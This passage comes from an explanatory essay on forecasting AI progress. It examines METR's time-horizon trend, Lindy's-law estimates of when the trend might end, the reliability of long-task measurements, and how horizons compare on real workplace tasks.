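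Supporters of the theory can add a third component to account for the later growth. But a theory that gains a component whenever growth continues can fit any past record. It can make forecasts only if its supporters can predict when the next component will arrive. Kurzweil's succession of computing paradigms had the same problem. Ge and colleagues accept that the data are not enough to determine whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave the question to experts in the field.

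### Lindy's law and the age of the trend

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, used the paper as his main example of assuming that a trend will bend just when one happens to be looking at it. His other examples are United Nations projections of birth rates and the solar deployment forecasts described earlier. He agrees that every exponential must eventually level off, and that the best way to predict when is to understand what drives it. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends using Lindy's law and expecting the process to last about as long again as it already has.

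He dates the AI trend to 2019, seven years earlier, and gives a 22% chance that it will end within another two years. The figure follows from assuming that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. Write a for its age and T for its total length. The fraction already past, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another r years if T is at least a + r, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + r). The chance of this is

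P(lasts r more years) = a / (a + r)

With a = 7 and r = 2, the chance of survival is 7/9, so the chance of ending is 2/9, or 22%. The chance of lasting another seven years is one half.

This corresponds to a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, and Alexander says he doesn't know what assuming such a distribution means for AI. With an exponent of 1, the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite. Alexander's wording of the law implies that the average is seven years. That requires an exponent of 2, which makes the chance of ending within two years 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

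The starting date matters as much. Alexander applies the law to the time since the trend last changed shape, which METR estimates happened around the start of 2024. In May 2026 the faster trend was 2.4 years old, so the law gives a 45% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown is lower than 45%.

People also start writing about a trend when it has become impressive, not at a random moment, so they may be seeing it late in its life. The fast fall in disk prices began around 1990, and Kryder and Kim extended it in 2009, when it was 19 years old. Under Lindy's law, it had a 5% chance of ending within a year, and it broke around 2010. One case cannot refute a probability of 5%. But Alexander's examples are all forecasters who expected a slowdown too early, and it would be just as easy to list people who extended an exponential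 too far.

Forecasters also know something about AI. Spending on training cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long, while AI systems that do research could speed up progress. This knowledge should shift their odds away from those given by Lindy's law, in one direction or the other. The law is more useful as a check on people who are sure the trend is about to end, which is how Alexander uses it, than as a source of exact probabilities.

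Another seven years of growth would also take the metric far beyond anything METR could measure. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours would grow to about 140,000 years of full-time work. Even at the original doubling time of seven months, it would grow to 55 years, and nobody could time a person on a task that long.

### Measuring horizons of a day or more

METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of 228 tasks. Only 31 of those tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success would fall to 50% is near or beyond the end of the data, so the estimate depends on a handful of results. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to 13 months of progress at the November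 rate.

In March 2026 METR also corrected its regression, which had mistakenly included a penalty term that affected the estimates.

The slope is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the line on a logarithmic axis is too high but its slope is unaffected. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertain human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

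If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent models would be too low relative to those of earlier ones. This could bias the slope, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

### Whether a tenfold step always means the same

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first step is much easier. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models completed it. METR's regression assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take, but Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve.

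The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. A slight improvement can therefore move a model's horizon from a few minutes to a quarter of an hour, with little change in its success rate at any task length. This flexible curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line, on all 12 measures used. The advantage came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period.

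Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability at the tasks, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the paper's corrected horizons do. METR's line therefore tracks ability on its tasks well, and the flat region did not create the upward trend. The minutes and hours on the vertical axis are less trustworthy than the line.

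This matters most for extrapolation, because the forecast is usually about the labels. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours. Nobody has measured how much harder a 300-hour task is for AI, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the near-straight relation to hold there. If the curve flattens again beyond a day, a modest gain in ability could raise the horizon from days to months. If it steepens, the horizon could stall even while models keep improving at the usual pace.

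A simple calculation shows how a small gain in accuracy can look dramatic when measured as a time horizon. If a task consists of n steps and a model gets each one right with probability s, it completes the task with probability sⁿ. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. With a 0.5% error rate, it takes 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task, so raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and co-workers that makes this argument about long plans. Real models also notice and correct some of their mistakes, which would lengthen the horizon further.

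### From checkable software tasks to other work

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between the two for questions about videos. They also cite a study by Mertens and co-workers, which found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of job tasks. A forecaster can still track progress in those fields, but a horizon in hours would mean little.

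Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR had acknowledged: a program scores every task, no task involves working with others, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Still, steady progress on harder software tasks is some evidence about programming jobs, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the metric is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The chart's fame is another reason for caution, because it gives developers a reason to train for tasks like METR's. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for longer horizons and investors studying the results.

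METR's November report added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by having a computer check the answers, but a computer can't check a choice of research direction nearly as easily.

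Records of AI use inside companies are a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through each month's two figures, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but October's figure is only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an estimate that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster.

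Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that real ability is growing much more slowly than forecasts imply. He estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes in Google's. Forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The two logistic curves for OpenAI also support his argument, since the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These values are rough because they lie well outside the range of the two data points. But they show how Naam's conclusion and a five-month doubling can both be right, because the agents succeeded more often at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

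The choice of reliability level affects a forecast more than the choice between METR's tasks and real ones. If the 50% horizon at work keeps doubling every five months, it will reach METR's 27 hours about 18 months after October 2026. If the 80% horizon keeps growing at the pace of those two curves, it will take more than ten years to reach 27 hours. Many employers need the higher reliability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
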